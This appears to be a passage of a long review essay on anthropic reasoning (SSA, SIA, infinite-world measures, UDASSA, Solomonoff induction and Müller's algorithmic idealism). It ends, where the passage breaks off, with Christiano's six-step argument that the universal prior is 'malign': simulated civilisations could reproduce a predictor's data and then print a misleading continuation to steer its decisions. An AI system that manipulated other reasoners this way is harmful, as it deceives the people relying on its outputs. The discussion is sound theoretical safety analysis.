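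*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2022) describes a device that has a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life on Earth in 2200. If it doesn't go off, humanity will last a billion years and spread beyond the galaxy. Because that future contains billions of times as many people, an SSA reasoner should be nearly certain that the device will go off, even though the physical risk is known precisely.

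SIA avoids this argument. Only one person has your evidence in either future, so the probability of early extinction stays at 10%. But Carlsmith points out that SIA has its own doomsday argument, developed by Katja Grace. It concerns the "great filter", which is whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to develop into a civilisation that spreads through space. Suppose that if the filter comes early, ten civilisations reach our stage and all spread, but if it comes late, ten million reach our stage and only ten spread. We would see about equally few signs of aliens either way, but a late filter means a million times as many civilisations like ours. SIA therefore favours the late filter by a million to one, which means we will almost certainly fail to spread.

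### Carlsmith's case for accepting the conclusion

Carlsmith agrees that the philosopher's confidence is a bad result, but argues that we should consider accepting it because SSA is just as presumptuous and has worse consequences.

In one of his examples, you are the only person in existence, and a boulder is rolling towards a puppy. You firmly resolve that, unless the boulder swerves, you will press a button that creates a trillion more people. If it doesn't swerve, you will have been the first of about a trillion people, which SSA treats as very unlikely, so being first is strong evidence that the boulder will swerve. Even if the physical chance of a swerve is one in a billion, the odds become about 1,000 to 1 in favour. An agent that chose whichever action would be the best news would pay for such a button.

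SIA has a milder version of this problem. Suppose a machine will make a trillion copies of you in sealed rooms if the boulder swerves, and you are about to enter a sealed room yourself. Before you enter, SIA gives a swerve its ordinary chance of one in a billion. Once you are inside, it gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour, and you could have predicted that change. In almost every run, the boulder does not swerve, and the only person in a sealed room is almost certain that it did. Carlsmith thinks this is less serious because an SIA agent does not expect the machine to help the puppy and has no reason to seek it out.

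He also uses a pair of cases from Stuart Armstrong to show that SSA's answer can depend on whether people died or never existed, a difference that seems irrelevant. In the first case, ten people wake in the dark, one wearing a red jacket and nine wearing blue. After an hour, a fair coin is tossed, and the nine die if it lands heads, while the one dies if it lands tails. A survivor should give heads 10% under either rule. In the second case, one person in red is created if the coin lands heads, or nine in blue if it lands tails. SIA still gives heads 10%, but SSA gives 50%.

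Carlsmith thinks it is a little unfair to imagine the philosopher losing bet after bet, since that would be extremely unlikely if SIA were right. He adds that nobody should be certain of SIA. Suppose an agent gives SIA 90% and SSA 10%, treating them as competing hypotheses, and the experiment produces a result that was certain under T1 but had a probability of 1/1,000 under T2. SSA had given that result a probability of about 1/2, so the agent's credence in SIA would drop to about 2%, and it would stop betting on T2 after that one loss.

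### Evidence for many universes

Isaacs and colleagues show that other rules can also favour large worlds. In their simplest model, each universe is a single room, equally likely to be black, white, red or green. There is either one universe or many, and you find yourself in a black room. The table shows how much this observation multiplies the odds that there are many universes under each rule. The figures for four universes come from Isaacs and colleagues, and those for a million follow from their formulas. Compartmentalised conditionalisation is the rule mentioned earlier that uses only the fact that someone has your evidence.

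| Rule | 4 universes, all inhabited | 4 universes, each with a 1 in 10 chance of life | A million universes, all inhabited | A million universes, each with a 1 in 10 chance of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised conditionalisation | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4 | 40 |
| SIA | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| SSA | 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 10 |

When life is rare, your existence is evidence for many universes under all three rules. Isaacs and colleagues prove that this holds for any rule that meets certain reasonable conditions. Under SSA, the effect can't exceed one divided by the chance of life in a universe. Under SIA, it grows with the number of universes, however common life is.

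Ignoring self-location does not make a reasoner less presumptuous. Isaacs and colleagues imagine someone who assigns a one-in-a-million probability to there being 10^100 universes and then reads a 410-page book of random letters. Compartmentalised conditionalisation updates on the fact that someone somewhere reads that exact text, which is nearly 10^100 times more likely with that many universes than with one. The odds of a multiverse therefore rise to about 10^94 to 1, and most ordinary books would have a similar effect.

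The philosophers Ian Hacking and Roger White object to this way of arguing for a multiverse. Hacking compares it to a gambler who sees a double six and concludes that there must have been many earlier rolls. Earlier rolls would make it more likely that someone had thrown a double six, but not that this throw would be one. Isaacs and colleagues agree that it isn't enough to know that some universe contains life. But they argue that Hacking and White have not shown that the probability of life in "my universe" is independent of how many universes there are, since you don't know which universe that phrase picks out. They are not happy with SIA's answer either, but don't think this is reason enough to reject it.

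### The case for SSA

*Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius, 2016) defends a rule close to SSA. Dorr and Arntzenius think the bias towards large populations is plainly unreasonable when applied to life in our own universe. Nobody knows how easily intelligent life evolves. If the universe is finite, a reasoner with this bias should already be confident that the average galaxy contains many inhabited solar systems, even though we have found none besides our own.

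Dorr and Arntzenius also argue that the conclusions SSA supports without new observations are less strange than they look. Suppose one theory implies that human-like creatures usually have DNA with two base pairs, as ours does, and another implies that creatures with three or more are 10,000 times as common as creatures like us. Discovering that our DNA has two would clearly support the first theory. The same reasoning applies if the theories differ about the number of toes instead, even though we have always known how many toes we have. It also applies if the other creatures are intelligent lizards rather than six-toed people, or the jovians of Hartle and Srednicki's parable. Dorr and Arntzenius see no reason to treat the jovians differently, unless their minds are so unlike ours that they hardly count as observers.

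This answers the jovian parable well, but it does not remove the doomsday argument or the boulder problem. Dorr and Arntzenius accept a similar result for a larger version of the copying coin. If one side of the coin leads to one observer and the other to 100, an observer who learns that it is the first observer should give the larger population a probability of only 1/101.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) cannot, in general, derive its preference for populous worlds by treating your existence as ordinary evidence. The probability that you exist would have to be proportional to the number of observers. If it were one in a trillion in a world with one observer, it would reach 100% in a world with a trillion and could not rise further in larger worlds. An SIA reasoner must therefore build the preference into its prior.

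### When some worlds are infinite

If the preference for worlds with more observers has no upper limit, a large enough population can outweigh any implausibility. For example, a hypothesis with a prior of 10^−50 that implies 10^100 copies of you is favoured over an ordinary one-copy world by 10^50 to 1. Carlsmith compares this to Pascal's mugging, in which someone wins an argument by promising a reward so large that its improbability no longer matters.

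An infinite world takes this to its limit. Suppose an agent gives an infinite world a prior of one in a billion and otherwise expects a world with N observers like itself. If we count only the first M such observers in the infinite world, the odds in its favour are about

M ÷ (10^9 × N)

These odds grow without limit as M increases. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, concludes that an SIA reasoner should believe with probability 1 that the universe is infinite. Evidence for a finite universe makes no difference as long as an infinite one remains possible.

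The self-sampling assumption (SSA) can instead make an agent certain that the world is not infinite. Once the agent has narrowed its location down to a finite group of observers, that group would be a vanishing share of an infinite reference class, so the agent would have zero probability of being in it.

SIA's certainty also leaves the agent unable to compare one infinite world with another. Carlsmith imagines an endless row of people. If a coin landed heads, one person in every million has a red jacket and the rest have blue, but if it landed tails, everyone has red. You see that yours is red. In any long finite stretch of the row, your red jacket would favour tails by a million to one. But the whole row contains infinitely many people in red either way, so SIA multiplies both priors by infinity and gives no answer. SSA, as Carlsmith defines it, also fails because it divides one infinite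 number by another.

### Priors that mix several ways of counting

Dorr and Arntzenius start with finite worlds, where your prior probability of having some property, given a complete description of the world, should equal the expected share of all observer time that has that property. For an infinite world, they suggest taking the share inside a sphere and letting the sphere grow. If black and white houses form an endless chessboard pattern, with one person born in each, the share in black houses approaches 1/2. As with the whole numbers, a different order could give a different answer, but that order would need a much more complicated rule.

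Sometimes several simple rules give different answers. Dorr and Arntzenius describe an infinite road with a wall across it. Houses are 100 metres apart to the west and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Counting the houses inside growing spheres gives a probability of 100/101 of living in the west, because the houses there are 100 times as dense. Counting outward through equal numbers of houses on each side gives 1/2.

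Their solution is to average over the simple measures:

probability of having property F = w₁ × μ₁(F) + w₂ × μ₂(F) + ...

Here μ₁(F) is the share the first measure gives to F, and the weights w add up to one. Simpler measures generally get more weight. If the two rules for the road get equal weight, the probability of living in the west is about 75%.

This approach avoids both of SIA's problems with infinity. Each measure gives defined shares that add up to one, so an infinite world gets no bonus for its size. The approach also lets an agent learn from a measure's failures. Suppose an agent gives 90% weight to the proper-time cutoff, which makes a background temperature of 2.7 kelvin almost impossible, and 10% to a measure that makes it common. After observing 2.7 kelvin, the agent will rely almost entirely on the second measure and can keep its theory of the universe. Dorr and Arntzenius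 argue that failed measures count against a theory only when every simple measure fails.

The designer still has to choose the weights. Dorr and Arntzenius doubt that there is a single correct way to measure simplicity. The designer must also decide what counts as an observer. If rocks count, being alive becomes strong evidence against worlds with many rocks. If only five-toed bipeds count, an agent that believed a finite number of them existed could never be persuaded that it wasn't one. Dorr and Arntzenius suggest allowing degrees of observerhood or averaging over several definitions.

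The definition matters less once an agent has reasonable starting beliefs. Dorr and Arntzenius show that, in finite worlds, the effect of new evidence depends only on how common that evidence is among those who share the agent's old evidence. But a designer writing a prior has to supply those starting beliefs.

### Totals that no action changes

An agent that is nearly certain the world is infinite also has trouble choosing what to do. Suppose it tries to maximise the total value of all lives. If infinitely many lives are good, the total is infinite whether or not the agent saves another thousand people. If infinitely many are bad as well, the total is undefined.

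SIA isn't needed to create this problem. If an agent gives any probability q above zero to a world with infinite positive value, each of its actions has an expected value of

q × ∞ + (1 − q) × a finite amount = ∞

Most agents could respond by ignoring the infinite worlds and basing their decisions on the finite ones. But an SIA agent gives the finite worlds zero probability, so it would be basing its decisions on worlds it was certain did not exist.

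A better response is to compare only what each action changes. Saving a thousand people then makes the world better by a thousand lives, whatever else the world contains. This works as long as the agent affects a finite number of people. But if the agent has infinitely many duplicates that all choose as it does, and it counts the results of all their choices, each option changes infinitely many lives.

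The agent could average the results instead, but then it would need a measure. Suppose a policy benefits each household on the western part of the infinite road by 1 and harms each household on the eastern part by 10. Averaging over growing spheres gives a gain of about 0.9 per household, while counting equal numbers of houses on each side gives a loss of 4.5. Whether the policy was good would therefore depend on the weights that Dorr and Arntzenius leave open as a matter of belief. Carlsmith considers indifference to finite effects a minor problem compared with ranking infinite outcomes and choosing between gambles on them.

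### A finite choice that SIA reverses

Weighting worlds by observers can also lead to bad decisions when every number is finite. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use identical agents to manage drug orders. In one hospital, a fault has corrupted the patient records and started extra copies of the agent, bringing the total there to a million. No agent can tell which hospital it is in. All the copies in a hospital control a single switch, and because they are identical, they all make the same choice.

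The agents can halt drug orders until staff have checked the records. Halting causes a loss of 100 if the records are sound, because it delays treatment. Continuing causes a loss of 1,000 if the records are corrupt. The other two outcomes cause no loss.

| Basis for the decision | Probability of the fault | Expected cost of halting | Expected cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hospitals with the fault | 0.1% | 99.9 | 1 |
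| Weighted by number of copies (SIA) | 99.9% | 0.1 | 999 |

On the first basis, the agents should continue. On the second, they all halt, and the 999 unaffected hospitals lose a total of 99,900 to save the other one 1,000.

The SIA probabilities are accurate in one sense, since about 99.9% of all copies are in the faulty hospital. The mistake is the same double counting as with the copying coin, because each copy also treats the hospital's whole loss as the result of its own choice. If each copy counts only a millionth of that loss, the expected loss from continuing falls to about 0.001, and continuing is again the better choice by about 100 to 1.

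The correction depends on what each copy controls. If each copy controlled the drugs for a different patient, and the losses in the table applied to each patient, a fault would put a million patients at risk. Halting would then be the right policy, and dividing the loss by a million would be a disastrous mistake.

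## Weighting observers by length of description

SIA lets a large enough population outweigh any prior, while SSA's answers depend on a reference class that nobody knows how to choose. Another approach weights each observer by the number of bits needed to specify it. The total weight is limited, so copies in a crowded or infinite world have to share it. The approach comes from algorithmic information theory, which studies how far data can be compressed.

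### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer, given the right program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, written K, is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print that string. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A typical record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

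No algorithm can compute K for every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to know what all the shorter ones do. Some of the shorter programs may still be running, and no general method can determine whether they will ever print anything more.

The universal prior uses the same machine to assign probabilities. Suppose you toss a fair coin to choose each bit of the machine's program. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

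M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over the programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the number of bits the machine reads before it has printed x. A program ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight, so the shortest programs usually contribute most of the total.

Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964, uses this prior to predict what comes next. After seeing x, it gives the next bit a probability of M(x1) ÷ M(x) of being 1. (Some programs stop printing after x, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, and users of the method often rescale them.)

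The main argument for the method is a convergence theorem. If a computable process generates the data, whether deterministic or random, then with probability 1 the predictions approach the true probabilities as the data accumulate. For example, suppose a fixed rule produces the data, and describing the rule takes 100 bits more than describing a fair coin. The rule starts out about 10^30 times less probable than the coin. But the rule predicts every bit with certainty, while the coin gives each bit a probability of 1/2, so the rule's probability relative to the coin's doubles with every bit observed. The two hypotheses are equally probable after 100 bits, and after 120 the rule is about a million times more probable.

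The theorem covers only predictions. If two programs have the same output, no data can change their relative weights. One program might simulate our physics directly, while the other simulates a simpler world whose inhabitants have built a simulation of our physics. The difference matters if those inhabitants can choose what the program prints.

### From worlds to observer-moments

A prior over worlds does not determine what you should expect to see when observers in the same world see different things. UDASSA addresses this by applying the universal prior to observer-moments. The name combines "universal distribution", another term for the prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption", the idea that you should think of your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments.

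According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on its history, the computer engineer Wei Dai first proposed the idea on a mailing list, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. By then Dai had given it up in favour of a theory about choosing actions. Another early supporter, the cryptographer Hal Finney, set it out in *Summary of UDASSA*. An observer-moment is treated as a pattern of information, and its weight is the probability that a random program prints that pattern:

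weight of m = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over the programs p that print m

One way to print your present experience is to list it bit by bit, but that would take an enormous program. Finney strongly suspected that most of the weight comes from programs with two parts. The first part generates a universe from its laws and starting conditions, and the second part, a pointer, picks out one observer-moment in it. If the two parts take w and a bits, they contribute

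2^−(w + a)

Weighting observers by length of description extends the usual preference for simple theories. If two worlds are equally simple, you are more likely to be in the one where a shorter description is enough to locate you. Within a single world, you are likewise more likely to be in a place that takes a shorter description to locate.

Nobody has proved that the shortest programs divide this neatly. A program might save bits by using the same code for both parts, for instance by treating the description of the laws as an address. The calculations below assume the division holds.

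### What extra copies add

Suppose a world contains n identical copies of you and the pointer picks one from a list. Choosing among n items takes about log₂ n bits, so the total weight of all the copies is

n × 2^−(w + log₂ n) = 2^−w

Under this weighting, the total weight of an observer's copies doesn't depend on how many there are. If a world contains a million copies, picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, so each copy gets about a millionth of the weight that a single copy would have had. The self-indication assumption (SIA) would instead multiply the weight of that world by a million.

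In Carlsmith's case of the presumptuous philosopher, pointing to one of T1's trillion observers takes about 40 bits, and pointing to one of T2's trillion trillion takes about 80. The extra bits reduce the weight of each T2 observer enough to offset their greater number. The total weight is the same under both theories, so they stay at even odds, and an experiment that favours T1 by 1,000 to 1 has its normal effect.

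*“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a collection of Dai's old posts, includes a case that shows the difference. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. He then asks whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if you answer correctly. If every copy counts equally, the probability of 0 is 91%. Dai would still answer "no", because that answer helps the family in nine cases out of ten. In a comment on the collection, a reader points out that specifying a particular copy takes about log₂ 90 extra bits, so the universal prior should leave the probability at 10%. The belief would then agree with Dai's answer, although his broader point was that the number of copies doesn't affect what happens to the family.

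The cancellation depends on the kind of pointer. Suppose pointers are addresses in space, and it takes 800 bits to specify any place in a certain universe. A thousand copies then have a thousand times the weight of one, because adding copies doesn't make the addresses longer. Finney accepted this and wrote that "copies count". If the universe doubles in size and the copies stay equally dense, there are twice as many copies, but each address is one bit longer, so the total weight is unchanged. With such pointers, total weight is proportional to the density of copies. The presumptuous philosopher problem therefore returns if T2 has more observers than T1 in the same volume.

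Even then, the advantage of a crowded world has a limit. The machine must be able to detect where each pointer ends, so the pointers' total weight cannot exceed one. One standard code that meets this requirement uses 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits each for rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and so on. These groups have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to one. An infinite corridor with a copy of you in every room therefore has only twice the weight of a corridor with a copy in room 1 alone, whereas under SIA you would be certain that the corridor was infinite.

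We can also apply both kinds of pointer to the copying coin, with one copy on heads and two on tails. In the table, we assume that the two worlds have descriptions of equal length.

| Rule | Heads | Tails, room 1 | Tails, room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA (copies only in the class) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| UDASSA, copy picked from a list | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| UDASSA, room-number code | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

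UDASSA therefore does not settle the dispute between SSA and SIA until we know which pointers are shortest. That is very hard to find out because no general method exists for finding shortest programs.

### Why a fluctuation is expensive to find

The same reasoning greatly reduces the weight of Boltzmann brains. Suppose your memory consists of N bits, and that random matter reproduces it exactly with a probability of 2^−N at any given place. A region with L places then contains about L × 2^−N brains with your memory. Each address costs log₂ L bits, so each brain has a weight of 1/L, and their total weight is

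L × 2^−N × 1/L = 2^−N

A larger or longer-lived universe contains more brains that arise as random fluctuations with a given memory, but their addresses are also longer, so their total weight stays the same. That total is about the weight the memory would have if a program simply listed it, because the address alone has to pick out a fluctuation with that memory, which takes as many bits as writing the memory down.

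An ordinary observer's memory takes fewer bits to describe because its parts have common causes. About 800 bits would specify any point in the observable universe, at any time since the Big Bang, to the smallest scale that physicists consider meaningful. A program must also record the results of the chance events that shaped the observer's past, but each result explains many memories. Suppose your memory contains a million bits, and a program can reproduce it from simple laws, an address and 100,000 bits of chance results. The ordinary observer then has about 2^900,000 times the weight of all the matching fluctuations in the region combined.

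A shorter program, however, could find a Boltzmann brain by first pointing to the ordinary observer and then searching the distant future for the first exact copy. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, that brain has about a millionth of the ordinary observer's weight. Pointing to the second or third copy takes even more bits, so even exp(10^122) brains would not add much. You would have a small but fixed probability of being a Boltzmann brain, however many there were. An agent could usually ignore this probability, since a Boltzmann brain can do little before it vanishes. But the 20-bit figure depends on the machine, and on some machines the search through fluctuations is the shorter instruction.

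### Copies that are easy to find

Unequal weights keep the total finite in an infinite world, but they also apply in small worlds, where they are hard to justify. With the room-number code, a copy that knows the coin fell tails should be 80% confident that it is in room 1. A bet that pays $1 in room 1 and costs $3 in room 2 then has an expected gain of 20 cents, so the copy should accept it. Both copies accept, and together they lose $2 every time. The copy in room 2 is as real as the copy in room 1, and its belief is wrong only because the code gives less weight to a room number that takes longer to write.

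Some supporters of UDASSA prefer to treat the weights as degrees of concern, so that a copy with a longer description matters less instead of being less probable. This avoids the strange claim about probability, but its ethical implications are no better. In the same code, room 100 takes 13 bits, so its occupant counts for 1/4,096 as much as the occupant of room 1. Sparing the copy in room 1 a minute of pain would matter more than sparing the copy in room 100 two days of it.

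Room numbers are only an illustration, and the shortest pointers are almost certainly something else. But any method of pointing gives some observers shorter descriptions than others. An observer who is unusually tall, or who lives beside an easily identified black hole, may take fewer bits to specify than other observers. An agent could even try to change its own weight. Suppose its normal address takes 800 bits, but "beside the tallest monument in the universe" takes only 100. By building that monument, the agent would multiply its weight by 2^700. If it valued outcomes in proportion to these weights, building the monument would be worth more than almost anything else it could do.

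Supporters regard a similar effect in computers as an advantage. Suppose a computer running a mind is two atoms thick, and each layer could do the computation alone. Anyone who counts minds has to decide when splitting the layers turns one mind into two. If pointers pick out layers of atoms, there are two pointers before and after the split, so the total weight stays the same. But the mind in a two-layer computer then has twice the weight of the same mind in a one-layer computer. If weight measures how much the mind's existence matters, a simulated agent should treat losing one layer as equivalent to a 50% chance of being shut down, even though it could not notice the loss. A pointer that tracked the computation rather than the atoms would remove this effect.

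It is also unclear why a short pointer should pick out an observer. Locating a particle takes far fewer bits than locating a person's stream of experience. Finney recognised that his principle seems to suggest that "you might be a table, or the number 3". He responded by considering only patterns similar to us in nature and complexity, which is close to choosing a reference class. An agent that uses UDASSA only for prediction can avoid this step, because it compares only programs that print its own evidence. Under its prior, however, something much simpler will still have been more likely.

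### The choice of machine

All these numbers depend on the machine. One universal machine can imitate another after reading a suitable prefix. If the prefix is c bits long, the weights on the two machines differ by a factor of at most about 2^c. Algorithmic information theorists usually treat c as unimportant because it doesn't grow with the amount of data, but it can be arbitrarily large. If c is 100, the weights can differ by a factor of about 10^30. After ten zeros, a machine with an ordinary instruction set may give more weight to another zero, while one with a built-in instruction for "ten zeros, then ones" may give more weight to a one.

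The convergence theorem reduces this problem for predictions about a single stream of data, because predictions based on either machine will eventually fit the pattern. It doesn't help with exact duplicates, because they have the same evidence, and no observation can correct a machine that gives more weight to one of them until their experiences differ. For example, if an agent must bet on its room number before opening the door, the billions of bits it has already seen don't help it choose.

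Requiring a simple machine, such as one based on a familiar programming language, doesn't settle which machine to use, because measuring a machine's simplicity requires another machine. A machine that seems natural to us may only reflect how human minds work. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objected that preferring one of the infinitely many universal machines needs a justification, and that "we don't even know what that justification might look like".

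Dai also worried that the universal prior leaves out worlds that no program can generate. Dai warned that an AI built on UDASSA would be "forever stuck" believing that non-computable phenomena can't exist, whatever evidence it saw. Dai considered instead weighting objects by the length of their description in set theory, which covers much more of mathematics. But this raised the questions of which version of set theory to use and whether some things might lie beyond that version too.

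Two of the main objections to Solomonoff induction are that the choice of machine is arbitrary and that the prior cannot be computed. The standard replies are that all the machines agree in the end, and that an agent can approximate the prior, for example by running every program up to some length for a limited time. These replies conflict, because approximations based on different machines may never agree.

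The conflict follows from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable method that assigns a probability to each next bit, a program can build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the method assigns the lower probability. This sequence is computable, but the method never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. It gives the first 100 bits a probability of at most 2^−100, and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Every computable method therefore misses some computable pattern. A second method may allow for the pattern that the first one misses, and the two can then move towards complete disagreement as they receive more of the same data.

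A designer must therefore choose between the ideal prior, which converges but cannot be used by any agent, and a computable version that is not guaranteed to converge. Designers could all agree to exclude the same patterns, but that would be a substantive assumption about the world, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. A physical agent acts on what it can calculate, so saying that it "really" holds the ideal prior and merely calculates with an approximation does not avoid this choice.

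### Chances of what comes next

UDASSA gives weights to single moments but doesn't link them. Suppose you are copied, and the copy is then copied again. You can use UDASSA to weight the three people who exist at the end, but not to decide whether to expect to be the original with probability 1/2, because you went through one duplication, or 1/3, because there are three people.

The physicist Markus Müller starts from the question of what happens next. His *Law without law* (2017) connects cosmology's puzzles about duplicates and Boltzmann brains with the question of what happens to someone in a computer simulation. He now calls his view algorithmic idealism. In *Realism about the external world* (July 2026), he debates it with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external physical world.

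The basic objects in Müller's theory are self states, which are patterns containing everything about an observer at one moment, including unconscious memories. A self state need not be conscious, and it has no location. Several brains in a universe may represent your self state, but you are not one of those brains. Müller compares asking which brain you are to asking whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or those on your right.

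The theory replaces self-location with a law about how one state follows another. In the simplest version, a self state is a string of bits that grows by one bit at a time, and the chance that y comes next after x is

P(y | x) = P(xy) ÷ P(x)

where P is the universal prior, rescaled so that the chances add up to one. What happens to you next is thus what Solomonoff induction would predict from a complete description of your present state. Müller regards these chances as objective but private, since nobody else can check which transition you experienced. He describes this version as preliminary, partly because it assumes that observers never forget anything.

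He then has to explain why we seem to live in a stable world. His answer is a theorem. Let μ be the probabilities that some computable world would give for the experiences of an observer at a certain place in it. Then, with a probability of at least 2^−K(μ),

P(y | x) − μ(y | x) → 0 as x grows longer

The theorem guarantees some minimum chance that your experiences will come to look as if you lived in that world, and this minimum is larger for simpler worlds. It may still be tiny, about 10^−301 if K(μ) is 1,000 bits, so the theorem favours simple worlds in general but does not show that ours was likely.

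A second theorem concerns other people. If your friend's self state is much more complex than the laws that govern what you see them do, the chances of your friend's experiences are close to the chances of what you see happen to them. Müller expects this to hold for the people we normally meet. Where it fails, as it might in some simulations, you could see someone have an experience that was very unlikely from their own point of view.

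Müller argues that the number of Boltzmann brains is irrelevant on this view. You can't ask whether you are one, only whether your next experiences will be like those of a typical Boltzmann brain that survives for a moment, with matter falling apart and radiation pouring in. Normal life continuing takes fewer extra bits to describe than sudden chaos, so P gives it a much higher chance, however many Boltzmann brains the universe contains. He concludes that cosmologists cannot rule out a theory on the grounds that it predicts too many Boltzmann brains.

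### McQueen's objections

McQueen's main complaint is that it is unclear what the chances apply to. If a self is a basic thing that moves from one state to another, it can leave behind a body that has no self. Suppose a relative you are talking to makes an unlikely transition into the state of a disintegrating Boltzmann brain. You still see your relative chatting normally, but nobody seems to be there. Similarly, if surgeons put the two halves of a person's brain into separate bodies, the self would have to go with one half, leaving the other without a self.

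Selves could instead be loose groupings of states, as the philosopher Derek Parfit thought. Parfit could group states by their continuity in space and time, but Müller's states are not in space or time. There is a state in which you read the next sentence, another in which you reread this one, and another in which you stop reading, but nothing in the states themselves marks one of them as your future. Grouping each state with its most likely successor would make unlikely events impossible by definition, and it would fail when two successors were equally likely.

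Müller replies that the theory does not require selves. If Alice is duplicated n times in succession, there are 2^n people at the end, all conscious and all remembering being Alice. The theory assigns a probability to her experiencing each outcome, but there is no further fact about which of these people she became. He compares this to quantum mechanics, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean.

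The comparison is only partly convincing. Physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and compare their results, but Müller concedes that this is not generally possible here. Among Alice's 2^n successors, some will have records that seem to refute the theory. Müller answers that you are very unlikely to become one of them, but this answer relies on the probabilities that the theory itself assigns. He agrees that the meaning of P(y | x) needs more work.

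McQueen's other objection concerns Boltzmann brains. A self state includes information that the observer isn't aware of. In one of Müller's examples, an insect about to walk off a table might have signs of this in its nervous system without knowing it. A Boltzmann brain's outer layers might similarly contain signs of the chaos around them, which would make the brain's disintegration predictable and therefore likely. McQueen thinks that defining self states to exclude such signs would be ad hoc.

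Müller replies that nearly all Boltzmann brains lack such signs. Most fluctuations that produce a given brain are as disordered as they can be while still containing it, and the parts of a highly disordered system carry almost no information about each other. The brain's state therefore doesn't help to predict the noise it is about to encounter, which can only be described by writing it out in full. A brain on an ordinary planet shares a history with its surroundings, so each helps to predict the other.

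This seems to answer the objection as McQueen states it, although a rare brain with the right signs would still have good reason to expect chaos. It does not show that induction should take priority over counting, because the theory assumes that. Someone who accepts indifference could agree that the noise is incompressible and still expect it, because most brains in that state will soon experience it.

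The exchange also exposed a problem for any agent using the theory. P(y | x) depends on the agent's whole self state, but the agent can access only part of it. Müller accepts that he has not yet explained how an agent should form beliefs from that part.

The theory also doesn't give an agent definite probabilities when someone copies it. Suppose an operator makes 100 copies, of which 99 will see red and one will see blue. If the agent remembers many earlier rounds in which it usually saw red, it will predict red again by induction. For an agent that has never been copied, Müller offers only the rule of thumb that more compressible futures are more likely. An operator who wanted most of the copies to be right would do better to assign red a 99% probability.

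### A machine in place of a cutoff

Weighting by description length changes the measure problem because a cutoff can be a pointer. LessWrong's *UDASSA* calls the distribution universal in the sense that no other sampling rule can outperform it by more than a factor that depends on the rule's complexity. If a computable cutoff takes 500 bits to describe, the data can never favour it over the universal prior by more than a factor of about 2^500. An agent with this prior can therefore learn from a measure's failure, as it could with Dorr and Arntzenius's mixture.

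The youngness paradox, which came from the rapid growth in the number of new pockets, also seems to disappear, because a program can name our pocket first and then count forward 13.7 billion years inside it. The program then doesn't have to pick you out from everything that exists at that time, including the contents of all the newer pockets, which would take more than 10^61 extra bits. With the same code as for the room numbers, and with ages counted in years, 13 billion and 13.7 billion both take 67 bits. Observers at the two ages would then have equal weight, instead of differing by a factor of exp(10^60).

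Weighting by description length also resolves the alarm-clock paradox. A pointer can specify the sleeper and then the moment of waking, which takes about as many bits after a short nap as after a long one. The probability of a short nap therefore stays close to 1/2, without assuming that time will end.

These results depend on the choice of machine. Young observers would dominate again on a machine that had the proper-time cutoff as a one-bit instruction and needed 10^62 bits to name a pocket. That would be a perverse choice, and an agent that started with it could in principle learn to use other pointers, but only with an impossible amount of evidence. Smaller differences between reasonable machines are harder to dismiss. Cosmologists can discard a cutoff that predicts the wrong temperature, but two machines can yield the same prediction for every temperature and still differ in which of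 an agent's duplicates has the shorter description. A designer who chooses the language for the prior would therefore also choose how much weight each duplicate gets.

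## The argument that the universal prior can be manipulated

The choice of machine can give one duplicate more weight than another by accident. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that agents could also shift the weight of the universal prior on purpose. A short program can simulate a whole world, and the inhabitants of that world may want to influence someone who uses the prior. If they control what the program prints, they can match that person's data up to an important decision and then print something misleading. People call a prior "malign" if such programs carry much of its weight.

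Nobody has proved a theorem either way. The debate has taken place mostly in blog posts and comments, and parts of it rest on guesses about what alien civilisations would want.

### How a short program could contain manipulators

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument with the task of predicting what someone will type next. A program could do this by simulating any of the following:

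- the person and their immediate surroundings
- the whole Earth
- the universe from its beginning, followed by a search for the person's typing
- a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours

The universal prior weights programs by their length, regardless of how long they take to run. The universe probably began in a much simpler state than the Earth is in now, so a program that simulates all of cosmic history could be shorter than one that describes the Earth directly. A program that simulates the other universe could be shorter still, if that universe is simpler than ours.

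Xu compares this to an awkward version of Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. Text in quotation marks is exempt, and Python has a command that runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to use that command to run ordinary Python in quotation marks. If the awkward language had safety features that Python lacked, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

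Christiano's argument has six steps:

1. Some short programs simulate worlds with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves in some of these worlds.
2. Given enough time, that life spreads and gains control of much of its world.
3. Some civilisations discover how simple their laws are. They realise that a short program could generate their world and print whatever happens at some easily described place in it.
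4. Some of them care about what happens in other worlds.
5. They simulate other worlds, find someone who is about to use the universal prior for an important decision, and note the data that person has collected.
6. They reproduce those data at the easily described place, followed by a false continuation that favours the decision they want.

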